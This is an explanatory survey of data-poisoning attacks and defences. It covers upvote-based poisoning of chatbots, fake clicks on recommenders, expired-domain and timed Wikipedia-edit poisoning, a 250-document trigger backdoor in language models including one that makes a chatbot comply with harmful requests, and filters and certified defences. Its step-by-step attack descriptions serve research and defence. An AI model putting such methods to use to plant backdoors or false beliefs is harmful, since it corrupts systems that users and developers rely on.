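### Chatbots that learn from votes

Many chatbots let users give each reply a thumbs up or down, and some companies train on these votes. Training makes the replies users liked more probable and the ones they disliked less probable. Users can vote only on what the model wrote, which seems to leave little room for an attack.

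Hilel, Andreas and colleagues (2025) show in *LLM Hypnosis* that an attacker can get the model to write the poison. The attacker asks the model to flip a coin and reply with one of two sentences, for example that a "wag" is an animal in the African jungle or that Wag is a dog-walking app. The attacker then upvotes the false reply or downvotes the true one. After training on the votes, the model is more likely to prefer the false claim, even when the prompt doesn't mention a coin.

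The coin flip helps the attacker because votes change the model most when both replies are equally likely. Let p be the probability of the false reply, and suppose training adjusts a score z, with p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). An upvote for the false reply raises z in proportion to 1 − p. The attacker gets that reply in a share p of attempts, so the average increase per attempt is proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest when p is ½. It falls to zero if the model never writes the false reply, because the attacker has nothing to upvote, or if the model always writes it, because p can't rise any further.

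The researchers tested the attack on Zephyr-7B-beta, a model with 7 billion parameters. The table shows how often the model gave the planted answer a higher probability than a sound alternative.

| Planted content | Poisoned votes | Ordinary votes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented things, coin-flip prompt | 200 | 1,800 | 5% | 51% |
| Invented things, coin-flip prompt plus the question | 200 | 1,800 | 5% | 65% |
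| False financial news | 1,000 | 2,000 | 27% | 85% |
| False financial news | 1,000 | 10,000 | 32% | 73% |
| Insecure code | 2,000 | 3,000 | 0–3% | 53% |

The insecure code disabled a check that a program is connected to the right server. Hilel and colleagues write that a few hundred poisoned votes were enough for this, but 40% of 5,000 examples is 2,000. The model's score on a general knowledge test barely changed in any of the experiments, so a routine test would not have revealed the attack.

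These percentages come from a choice between two prepared answers, so they don't show that the model would tell half its users about wags. The ordinary votes also did little to counter the attack, because they concerned unrelated subjects and came from a dataset that Zephyr had already trained on. Real users might ask about the same news and downvote the false version.

Poison made up at least 9% of the data in every row of the table. One person could easily cast 200 votes, but not 10% of all the votes on a popular chatbot. The experiments also simulated the feedback instead of attacking a real service, which might limit or filter votes. A 2026 version of *LLM Hypnosis* reports that the attack doesn't depend on KTO, the training method used in the original experiments, because it also works with DPO, another common method.

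### Clicks on live services

Clicks are even easier to fake than votes, and researchers have tested them on real websites. Many sites recommend items under a heading such as "People who viewed this also viewed". They count how often visitors view two items in the same session, called a co-visit, and adjust for how popular each item is. In the method YouTube published, the similarity of items i and j is

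w_ij/(w_i w_j),

where w_ij is the number of co-visits and w_i and w_j are the items' total views.

This formula makes obscure items easy to promote. Suppose a video with 5,000 views shares 100 co-visits with a popular clip. A target video with 500 views and no co-visits needs only 11 fake ones to overtake the 5,000-view video, because 11/511 is more than 100/5,000. YouTube excluded videos with very few views, which blocks the most extreme cases.

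Yang, Gong and Cai (2017), in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, tested this on YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn. They used one computer and a service costing about $10 a month that made its traffic appear to come from more than 100 places. On each site, they tried to promote 20 items and suppress 20 others. They spent a week estimating how the recommender worked, then ran the attack for three weeks.

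On YouTube, the computer made about 2,400 fake co-visits every 12 hours and played each video for around three minutes so that the view would count. By the end, the average promoted video appeared beside more than 200 other videos, which together had over 600,000 views. Those were past views, so the figure indicates the potential audience, not how many people saw the recommendation.

The effect was smaller on other sites. A promoted restaurant on Yelp appeared beside more than 20 others, and a LinkedIn profile gained about 15 appearances. eBay gave much more weight to visits from registered users, so Yang, Gong and Cai opened 10 accounts there. Suppressing an item took more clicks than promoting one, because it meant promoting several others. The researchers kept the tests small and reported the weakness to the companies.

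Four years earlier, in *Take This Personally*, Xing, Meng and colleagues had changed what YouTube and Google showed to individual users. The victim visits a web page whose hidden code makes their browser send requests to YouTube or Google. The service records these as the victim's own viewing or searches and adjusts its recommendations.

On new YouTube accounts, the attack worked for all 100 channels tested. Among 22 volunteers with long viewing histories, 14 saw a promoted video beside each of three videos they chose to watch. On Google, one to three fake searches improved the position of 44% of the pages ranked second to tenth. They also moved 28% of the pages listed on the second or third page of results onto the first. Lasting changes were harder to make. Even with the best of 25 sets of fake searches, less than 1% of the lower-ranked pages reached the first page and stayed there.

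Most of this fake activity is not data poisoning in the usual sense, because it changes one person's history, not the shared model. The exception is a test in which volunteers watched two new videos one after the other, and YouTube linked the videos after fewer than 70 views of each. Because the link was in data that YouTube used for everyone, Xing and colleagues could then add the first video to a victim's history and have YouTube recommend the second.

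### Web pages that change after someone has checked them

Developers of large models collect images and text from millions of sites. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an attacker can be sure of getting content into the training data without having to guess which sites developers will use.

One attack uses expired web addresses. Many image datasets are only lists of addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the pictures separately. If the owner of a site stops paying for its address, anyone can buy it and put different pictures there. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of any of the ten datasets studied. In LAION-400M, which lists about 400 million images, 0.01% is about 40,000 pictures.

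Carlini and colleagues bought a few expired addresses for each dataset and recorded who requested the missing pictures. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They served no poison, but simulated targeted attacks on their own copy of LAION-400M, using addresses that would have cost $1,000 in total. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, made a model misclassify a chosen picture in 60% of trials. In a second test, replacing the same number made a safety filter wrongly flag a chosen picture as indecent more than 90% of the time.

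The second way is to edit Wikipedia just before it is copied. Volunteers remove most vandalism quickly, but developers train on copies of the whole encyclopedia, which Wikipedia makes twice a month. Wikipedia copies the articles in a fixed order at a steady speed, so an attacker can predict when a given article will be copied, usually to within about 30 minutes. A malicious edit made shortly before then may stay in the copy even if a volunteer removes it from the site an hour later.

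Carlini and colleagues estimated that 6.5% of such edits to the English Wikipedia would get into the copy. Their estimates for the other languages they studied ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. They worked from records of how quickly volunteers had undone past edits and made no edits themselves.

Poisoning the reported 6.5% of Wikipedia would require editing every article. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned articles in the copy used for training would need about 3,850 edits, and Wikipedia would probably block the accounts long before that. However, the estimate allows only one attempt per article, and an attacker could try again.

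After the researchers reported the first problem, the maintainers of six datasets published digital fingerprints of the original images, which let developers detect replacements. Such records cannot help if the page was malicious from the start.

### 250 documents and a backdoor

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch to measure how many poisoned pages it takes to compromise a large language model, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so larger models trained on more text.

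Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The attack aimed to make the model produce gibberish whenever it saw the trigger. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted the attack as a success if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

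The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 at every model size. The 250 documents worked about equally well on the smallest and largest models, although they made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest and 0.00016% for the largest.

This is a backdoor, and the models wrote normal text without the trigger, so the result doesn't mean that 250 documents can make a language model worse in general. The number probably stayed so constant because extra clean text rarely contains the trigger phrase and so does little to make the model unlearn the response. A false claim about a common subject would have to compete with everything else written about it.

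Two further experiments gave similar results. In one, a model with 6.9 billion parameters learned to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen and hardly on their share of the data, which ranged from 0.1% to 5%. In the other, the researchers poisoned the later training that teaches a chatbot to refuse harmful requests, so that it would comply if the request contained a trigger. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

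It is less clear whether such a backdoor would survive in a finished product. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language switch. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the gibberish backdoor survives the training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot. Today's leading models also have far more than 13 billion parameters.

Anthropic, whose researchers ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, argues that publishing it helps defenders more than attackers. It reasons that getting any particular page into the training data is a bigger obstacle for attackers than the number of documents needed, since someone who could guarantee one page could simply make it longer. Expired addresses and timed edits offer ways around that obstacle, although Carlini and colleagues demonstrated the effects of poison only on image datasets.

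### Poisoning as protest

Some people poison training data openly because they object to how companies collect it. Nightshade, a free tool from the University of Chicago, lets artists alter their pictures before posting them. If the picture shows a dog, a person still sees a dog, but an image generator trained on the picture and its caption learns to associate the word "dog" with features of something else. Its developers say they want to make training on unlicensed images expensive enough that companies will pay artists instead. In their tests, fewer than 100 altered images could corrupt what a generator drew for one chosen word.

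Campaigns in 2026 have had broader aims. According to TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, some supporters want to flood the internet with misleading AI-generated text, while others discuss uploading deliberately corrupted information. They hope less reliable models will discourage companies from taking creative work or building ever larger systems.

These campaigns are unlikely to achieve much through volume alone. Large models tolerate a lot of random error, and degrading them overall would probably require poisoning a large share of their training data. The 250-document attack doesn't help here because it affects only prompts containing the trigger. Nightshade has a better chance because it concentrates its poison on one word at a time.

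Critics mainly object that poisoning harms other people. TechRadar points out that the big AI companies filter their data, while systems in hospitals, banks and government agencies may learn from narrower datasets with fewer checks. More false information online also worsens existing problems with chatbots. A defender of Nightshade can answer that an altered picture affects only developers who train on it, and that they could have asked for permission. That defence is weaker for false text, which also misleads human readers. The risk to hospitals also depends on where their developers get data, since a model trained only on patient records isn't exposed to poisoned web pages.

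### Text that a system only looks up

Planted text can mislead a chatbot without being in its training data. Many chatbots search the web when someone asks a question and add the results to the model's input. In May 2024, Google's AI-written search summaries advised people to put glue on pizza, apparently because of an old joke on Reddit, which the search could supply even if the model hadn't learned it in training.

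Deleting the Reddit comment or excluding it from the search solves the problem if the system only looked the comment up, but a model that learned from it can still repeat the false claim after the comment is gone. Asking the same question with web search switched off helps show which happened, although a model can also make up a false answer without having learned it from the comment.

An attacker can combine the two methods. Anthropic gives the example of a model that has been poisoned to produce gibberish when it reads a trigger, and that then looks up a page containing the trigger. The poison is in the training data, but anyone who can edit the page can activate the backdoor.

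### Reported incidents

The most famous example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew within a day because it was posting racist and abusive messages. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability, but didn't describe the vulnerability. Users could make Tay repeat their words by asking it to, which involves no learning. Tay may also have learned from its conversations, but Microsoft's statement doesn't establish that this caused the abuse.

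The evidence for attacks on spam filters is better, and it confirms that real attackers have tried feedback poisoning. Elie Bursztein, who led Google's research on abuse, wrote in 2018 that spammers had tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting large amounts of spam as legitimate. Bursztein counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018, but didn't say how much extra spam reached people's inboxes.

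User votes have also changed a widely used chatbot, though not through a known attack. As Hilel and colleagues recount, OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that learning from user feedback had unexpectedly made a model "sycophantic", or too eager to please. The incident doesn't show that one user could plant a chosen claim in such a model.

Other searches have found little. In 2008, Mason noted that he had not seen spammers use a similar attack on spam filters, though it had been public for four years. Carlini and colleagues searched two image datasets for web addresses that had changed both owner and content. They found one in the smaller dataset, and its new owner was showing advertisements. They checked a few thousand addresses in the larger dataset and found nothing malicious.

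The number of attacks is unknown. Companies rarely publish what their filters catch, and a model with a backdoor behaves normally until someone uses the trigger. The search by Carlini and colleagues could detect pages that had changed hands, but not poison that a site's original owner had planted.

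## Can poison be removed, or its damage bounded?

Poison can be only partly removed, and its damage only partly bounded. Filters remove much of the poison made by attackers who ignore them, but an attacker who plans for a filter can often get past it. Proofs can bound the damage from every attack that changes no more than a stated amount of the training data, but that amount is small. On CIFAR-10, one such proof holds for only half of the test images, with up to 392 wrong labels out of 50,000.

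### How filters choose what to remove

Removing suspicious examples before or during training is called sanitisation. Four kinds of filter show the main ideas.

Reject on negative impact (RONI) caught the dictionary attack on SpamBayes. The developer trains a small model with and without a new example, and rejects the example if it lowers accuracy on held-out data too much. This takes a training run for every candidate, and it misses poison that does harm only when many examples are combined. In the worst CIFAR-10 attack by Jagielski and colleagues, 144 images lowered one group's accuracy by 74 points. That is about half a point per image, too little to notice on the hundred or so test images in such a group.

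Jagielski and colleagues introduced TRIM in a 2018 study of regression, where the model predicts a number. TRIM fits a model, keeps the examples with the lowest loss, refits on those, and repeats until the selection stops changing. Suppose the data are 9, 10, 10, 11 and a poisoned 30, and the model is their average, 14. TRIM keeps the four values closest to 14, which drops the 30 and brings the average to 10. The developer has to guess how many examples to keep.

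SEVER compares examples' gradients instead of their losses. A few poisoned examples can move a model only if their gradients are large and point in a similar direction. SEVER computes each example's gradient at the trained model, finds the direction in which the gradients vary most, removes the examples whose gradients extend furthest along it, and retrains.

Distance filters are simpler and need little or no training. The developer gives each example a score and discards, say, the 5% of each class with the highest scores. The score can be:

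- the distance to the average of the example's class (a sphere filter)
- the same distance measured only along the line between the two class averages (a slab filter)
- the distance to the fifth-nearest training example
- the part of the example that the main patterns in the data do not explain.

Nearly all of these methods use the poisoned data to decide what is normal. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) calls outlier removal brittle for this reason.

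### A bound in 2017, and attacks that pass the filters in 2018

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, calculated a limit on the damage from any attack, known or new, whose poison passes the filter. For any model θ, the loss after the attack is at most about

(average loss of θ on clean data) + ε × (highest loss of θ on any example that passes the filter),

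where ε is the ratio of poison to clean data. Suya and colleagues' later bound has the same form with θ fixed as the clean classifier. Steinhardt and colleagues searched for the θ that makes the limit smallest. At each step, the algorithm finds the permitted example with the highest loss and adjusts the model to reduce the total. The examples found along the way also form an attack, so comparing its damage with the limit shows how much room remains for a better one. The limit is approximate. It assumes that training and test losses are close, and that the filter does not remove too much useful clean data.

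They first gave the defender an unrealistic advantage, a filter that knew the true class averages. With poison equal to 30% of the clean data, no attack could push an SVM's error above 7% on MNIST 1–7 or 10% on Dogfish, and the attacks they tried reached at most 4%. Suya and colleagues later attacked an unfiltered SVM on Dogfish and raised its error to 28% with a third as much poison. The IMDB film reviews were much harder to protect. Even with the filter, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%, because text has many irrelevant features where an attacker can hide poison.

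A real filter has to estimate the averages from the poisoned data, so an attacker can shift them. MNIST 1–7 and Dogfish stayed safe with up to 5% poison, but 30% poison shifted the averages enough to raise the error on MNIST 1–7 to 40%.

The same three researchers then attacked the filters in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018). They used five filters, which were the four distance scores above and a one-round relative of TRIM that discards examples with high loss. Existing attacks failed against these filters. The paper's new attacks used two tricks.

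The first trick was to put the poison in a few tight clusters. Six nearly identical points each have five close neighbours, so the nearest-neighbour filter treats them as normal however far they lie from everything else. Clustering did not weaken the attack, since Koh and colleagues proved that two distinct points, repeated as needed, can do as much harm to a two-class SVM as any more varied set. The second trick was to add the filters to the attacker's optimisation as constraints, which limited the search to points that would pass.

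With 3% poison, Koh and colleagues' attacks raised a linear SVM's error from 3% to 24% on the Enron spam data and from 12% to 29% on IMDB, even with filters in place. Suya and colleagues later reported a 32-point rise on Enron with the same share of poison and no filters, so the filters may still have helped, though the two setups differed. Koh and colleagues assumed the attacker knew the clean data, the test data and the defence.

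They also found that stronger regularisation can make a model easier to poison. Regularisation limits the influence of any one example, as Biggio's group had noted, but it also makes the model less able to fit a few odd points as exceptions, so the poison may move the whole decision boundary.

### Cleaning with a few verified examples

A developer who has already found some poison can search for more of the same. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, compare every training image with a small set of images that an expert has checked. On CIFAR-10 the set has 22 images, two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two confirmed poisons. A network trained on a different dataset turns each image into a list of numbers, and SAGE estimates the probability that image i is poison as

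Σ exp(τ s_ij) g_j / Σ exp(τ s_ij),

summed over the verified images j. Here s_ij is the cosine similarity between the two images' lists, g_j is 1 for a poison and 0 for a clean image, and τ controls how much the closest matches dominate. SAGE removes the image if the result is at least 0.5. With τ at 13, an image with similarity 0.8 to both poisons and 0.5 to the 20 clean images scores 0.83 and goes. If its similarity to the poisons is only 0.6, it scores 0.27 and stays.

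Han and colleagues tested SAGE on clean-label targeted attacks with 500 poisoned images, 1% of the training set. The table shows the results for one of these attacks, Gradient Matching (the method behind Witches' Brew), at medium strength.

| Filter | Images removed | Poisons among them | Attacks that succeeded | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 95% | 94.9% |
| SAGE | 897 | 480 | 5% | 89.9% |
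| Deep k-NN | 225 | 39 | 10% | 90.1% |
| Meta-Sift | 1,000 | 51 | 40% | 89.5% |
| EPIC | 20,174 | 60 | 5% | 87.9% |

SAGE was by far the best at finding poison. EPIC did worse than chance, since removing 40% of the images at random would have caught about 200 poisons. But the two columns on the right are hard to explain by filtering alone. Deep k-NN left 461 poisons in place, yet the attack almost stopped working, and removing 225 images out of 50,000 should not lower accuracy by 5 points. The training probably differed in some other way between the undefended and defended runs. The results for another attack, Bullseye Polytope, are more convincing, because SAGE cut its success rate from at least 95% to zero while accuracy fell by less than a point.

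SAGE did less well against four backdoors, which still worked on 13% to 46% of test images, down from about 90% or more. A filter called FLARE suppressed all four better, but left the model only 46% to 55% accurate.

Collecting twenty-two verified images also requires inspecting many more than twenty-two. If 1% of the images are poisoned, an inspector who never makes a mistake has to check about 200 at random to find two poisons. Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional inspectors missed over 86% of poisons like these. At that miss rate, an inspector would have to check about 1,400. The method makes most sense after an incident, when an investigation has already found a few poisons.

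Han and colleagues suggest that an attacker could respond by making the poisons less alike, but they did not test this. The experiments also don't cover indiscriminate attacks, so they don't show whether newer filters would stop the 2018 attacks.

### Certificates from voting

A certificate guarantees that a prediction will not change under any attack, known or unknown, up to a given size. The most common method is partition aggregation, which Levine and Feizi published in 2021. The developer splits the training data into separate slices, trains one model on each, and uses the models' most common prediction. Each example's contents determine its slice, so adding one example affects only one model.

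Suppose 100 models vote 60 to 40 that an email is legitimate. If an attacker changes nine slices and turns all nine models, the vote is still 51 to 49. A tenth makes it 50 to 50, and the tie-breaking rule decides. In general, the prediction is safe against

⌊(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up − t)/2⌋

changed slices, where t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. Even a unanimous vote cannot tolerate more changes than half the number of slices.

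More slices therefore allow a bigger guarantee, but they leave each model with less to learn from. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, recount that 1,000 slices of CIFAR-10 gave a certified accuracy of 50% against 392 label flips, meaning that half of the test images were classified correctly and would still be after that many flips. Each model had only 50 labelled images, but the models performed acceptably because a separate network had first learned useful features from all 50,000 images without using the labels.

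That shortcut is safe if the attacker can change only labels. If the attacker can insert images, the shared features may be poisoned too, so each model must learn from its own slice alone. The developer then has to use fewer, larger slices, which lowers the limit. The problem is worse still for large models, because a certificate against the 250 documents that planted a backdoor in language models would need at least 500 models, each trained separately on at most 0.2% of the text.

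The voting formula also assumes that one bad example is enough to change a model's vote, but many models can withstand more. If each of the 100 models needed four wrong labels to change its vote, an attacker would need about 40 to overturn the 60–40 result, not ten. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, calculated how many wrong labels each model can withstand and added this to the vote count.

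They could do so because training an extremely wide neural network gives almost the same result as training an SVM or a kernel regression with a particular kernel, known as the neural tangent kernel. If C is small enough, every training example in that SVM has a dual variable of exactly C, whatever the labels are. The prediction is then just the sign of

Σ yᵢK(xᵢ, x),

a weighted vote of the training labels. Suppose the terms are 4, 3, 3, 2 and −2, which add up to 10. Flipping a label subtracts twice its term, so flipping the first leaves 2 and flipping the second as well leaves −4. The prediction survives any one flip but not two. For two classes, flipping the largest terms first is always the attacker's best plan, so the certificate is exact.

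Splitting the data can weaken a model that was already robust. On CIFAR-10 with strongly regularised kernel regression, the median correctly classified image was certified against 219 label flips with ten slices, but only 173 with 1,000 slices. On MNIST, the figures were 356 flips with 12 slices and 82 with 1,200. With a single SVM trained on all of CIFAR-10, some images remained certified up to 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels. The guarantees cover only changed labels and are exact only for infinitely wide networks, though the error shrinks as width grows. Mohgaonkar and colleagues acknowledge that a very small C may not give the best accuracy on clean data.

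### Certificates for graph neural networks

In *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024) presented the first exact certificate against poisoned labels for any neural network, designed with GNNs in mind. They too replaced the network with an equivalent SVM. They then replaced the inner training step of the attacker's bilevel problem with the conditions that every trained SVM satisfies. This gives a single problem with linear constraints and three yes-or-no variables per labelled node. Standard software can solve it exactly, but the time can grow exponentially, so the method works only for graphs with at most a few hundred labels.

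The main tests used the two largest classes of Cora-ML, with 20 labelled nodes. The attacker chose one set of label flips to change as many of 50 test predictions as possible. The worst single flip left 86.4% of a GCN's predictions unchanged, two flips left 55.6%, and three left 46.8%. A network that ignored the links kept only 66.0% of its predictions after one flip, so the links helped the GCN resist the attack.

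The damage depends on whether the attacker can tailor the flips to each node. With four flips, no node's prediction was safe from an attack designed for that node alone, but any one set of four flips left more than 40% of predictions intact. The 40% figure is more realistic, since a developer trains the model once and uses it for every node. Sabanayagam and colleagues also found that the guarantee often stopped falling between about three and six flips, and could not explain why. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) covers poisoned node features and backdoors in a similar way, but its certificates are not exact.

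Gosch and colleagues returned to voting to cover larger graphs and poisoned links. Plain slicing fails on graphs because they have too few labels and links to divide among the models. With 80 slices of Cora-ML, each model gets about ten labels for seven classes, and accuracy falls to about 40%, compared with 78.8% for one GCN trained on everything. Each model therefore first fills in its own slice by spreading the known labels to neighbouring nodes, adding its most confident predictions as further labels, and adding links between nodes that it predicts are in the same class. The guarantee still holds because each model uses only its own slice and data that the certificate assumes are clean. Accuracy typically recovers to between 70% and 80%.

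The next table gives the largest budget each certificate could cover. The share of certified nodes falls towards zero as the budget approaches this limit.

| Attacker changes | Graph | Slices | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Cora-ML | 80 | 40 of 843 labels |
| Labels | PubMed | 500 | 250 of 5,915 labels |
| Links | Cora-ML | 800 | 400 changes, in a graph of 7,981 links |
| Labels and links together | PubMed | 200 | 100 changes in total |
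| Labels and links together | Smaller graphs | about 10 | about 5 changes in total |

Gosch and colleagues report that the combined certificate gives hardly any certified accuracy on the smaller graphs against even one changed label or link. On a graph where it does work, accuracy without an attack is about 67%.

Link certificates also have to beat a network that ignores links, since poisoned links cannot affect it. Such a network classifies 74.0% of Cora-ML correctly. A certificate is useful only while its certified accuracy stays above that, and an ordinary GCN starts less than 5 points higher. On CiteSeer, the network without links was more accurate than the GCN, 70.4% to 67.5%.

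On the two-class Cora-ML task with 5% of labels changed, voting certified 66.5% accuracy and the exact method certified 68.7%. With 10% changed, voting certified 36.2% and the exact method 32.6%. Voting can certify higher accuracy than an exact method because the two certificates apply to different models. The voting certificate assumes that no one has altered node features or added nodes, so it doesn't protect against fake accounts like those in NIFA.

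### How many labels would change one prediction?

A developer might want to know the smallest number of wrong labels that could change a particular decision, such as a refused loan. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, defined this number as the fewest label changes for which some linear classifier fits all the changed labels and gives the target the attacker's answer. They proved that finding it is NP-complete even for linear classifiers. A proposed answer is quick to check, but no known method finds the best one quickly in every case.

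The proof turns a known hard puzzle, picking the fewest dots in a network so that every line touches a chosen dot, into a poisoning problem. Each dot becomes a training example labelled negative, and its score is its own weight. Each line becomes an example labelled positive, and its score is the sum of its two dots' weights and one shared weight. The target's score is the shared weight alone, and the attacker wants it to be negative. If the attacker succeeds without flipping the label of either dot on a line, all three weights are negative, which contradicts the line's positive label. So the attacker has to flip at least one dot's label on every line, or flip the line's own label, which never reduces the number of flips needed. Finding the fewest flips therefore solves the puzzle.

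The printed proof also allows the classifier to have a bias, which leaves a gap. With every weight at 4 and a bias of −10, each dot scores −6, each line 2 and the target −6, so the attacker gets the desired result without flipping anything. The theorem still holds, because adding enough copies of an all-zero example labelled positive prevents a negative bias and closes the gap.

Since the exact number is infeasible to compute for large datasets, Gupta and colleagues compute a lower and an upper bound. They get the lower bound by splitting the data into small parts, solving each part exactly, and adding up the answers. They get the upper bound by adding many copies of the target with the attacker's label, training a classifier, and counting the original examples it gets wrong. In one case, changing two labels made a linear classifier classify a handwritten 0 as a 4. The table gives averages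 for four of their 15 datasets. The last column shows how often a classifier trained on the flipped labels predicted the attacker's label.

| Dataset | Training examples | Lower bound | Upper bound | Attack worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 4s and 0s | 1,404 | 0.03 | 10.8 | 17% |
| Census income | 80,136 | 87 | 2,542 | 33% |
| Emo (text, BERT features) | 11,678 | 560 | 2,153 | 97% |
| Tweets (BERT features) | 18,000 | 0.3 | 3,795 | 99% |

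The gaps between the bounds are wide, and neither bound describes a real attack very well. The count includes every training example that the new classifier gets wrong, including those that an ordinary classifier would also get wrong. On noisy data such as tweets, much of the upper bound may be ordinary error. An attack can also succeed with fewer flips than the lower bound, because real training leaves some errors and the prediction can change before the model fits the labels perfectly. On Emo, a rival method that had access to the victim's model proposed an average of 232 flips for the targets where it found an answer, well under the lower bound of 560.

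### What do these defences promise a small group?

These defences do very little to protect a chosen group unless the developer checks that group separately. The 7% limit for MNIST 1–7 applies to average error, so a model could stay within it while misclassifying every member of a group that makes up 7% of the data. Filters can also harm a group by removing its legitimate data. If Welsh emails are 2% of legitimate mail and look unlike the rest, a distance filter that discards the most unusual 5% may remove all of them. In experiments by Jagielski and colleagues, TRIM made results worse for many groups. They also proved that, for some kinds of learner, no automatic method can reliably undo a subpopulation attack.

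Voting certificates apply to single predictions, so a developer can at least count how many predictions are certified within a group. The count will often be low. If 50 Welsh emails are spread at random over 100 slices, about 60 slices get none. One mislabelled Welsh email added to such a slice would be the only Welsh example that the slice's model trains on.

The most direct check is to test the model on verified examples from each group. In the census attack, accuracy on Black women with a high-school diploma fell from 91% to 77%. That drop would be obvious with 100 verified records from the group, since chance would typically move the measured accuracy by only about 3 points. With 20 records, chance would typically move it by about 6 points, so the drop could be mistaken for random variation. Finding 100 members of a group that makes up 1% of the population means checking about 10,000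 random records, unless the developer can search for members directly, which may require collecting data on race or health.

There are also many possible groups to check. Rose and colleagues attacked 2,736 groups in the census data, each defined by a combination of up to three features. A test with a 1% false alarm rate would flag about 27 of them after every retraining even if nothing was wrong. A developer could test fewer groups by clustering the data, as attackers do, and checking each cluster.

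Limiting how much each contributor can supply forces an attacker to use more accounts. If nobody may supply more than ten images, the 144-image attack needs 15 accounts instead of one. The limit does little where accounts are free, and it can hurt the people it is meant to protect. If three people supply 200 Welsh emails each, a limit of 50 cuts the honest Welsh mail from 600 emails to 150, and an attacker with three accounts can then supply just as many.

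Contributor limits also combine well with voting. If the developer assigns whole accounts, rather than single examples, to slices, a 60–40 vote is safe against nine malicious accounts, however much each uploads. However, a prolific honest contributor can then help only one model. PORE gets a similar guarantee for recommenders by sampling users.

Records of where each example came from are most useful after someone finds poison. If the developer stored the account, web address, date and a digital fingerprint for each example, they can use one confirmed poisoned example to find everything else from the same source. With a sliced model, only the affected slices need retraining. Keeping such records for billions of web pages takes storage and care, and records that identify contributors create a privacy risk. A developer who accepts only well-known sources will also lose some of the few sources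 that write about small groups.
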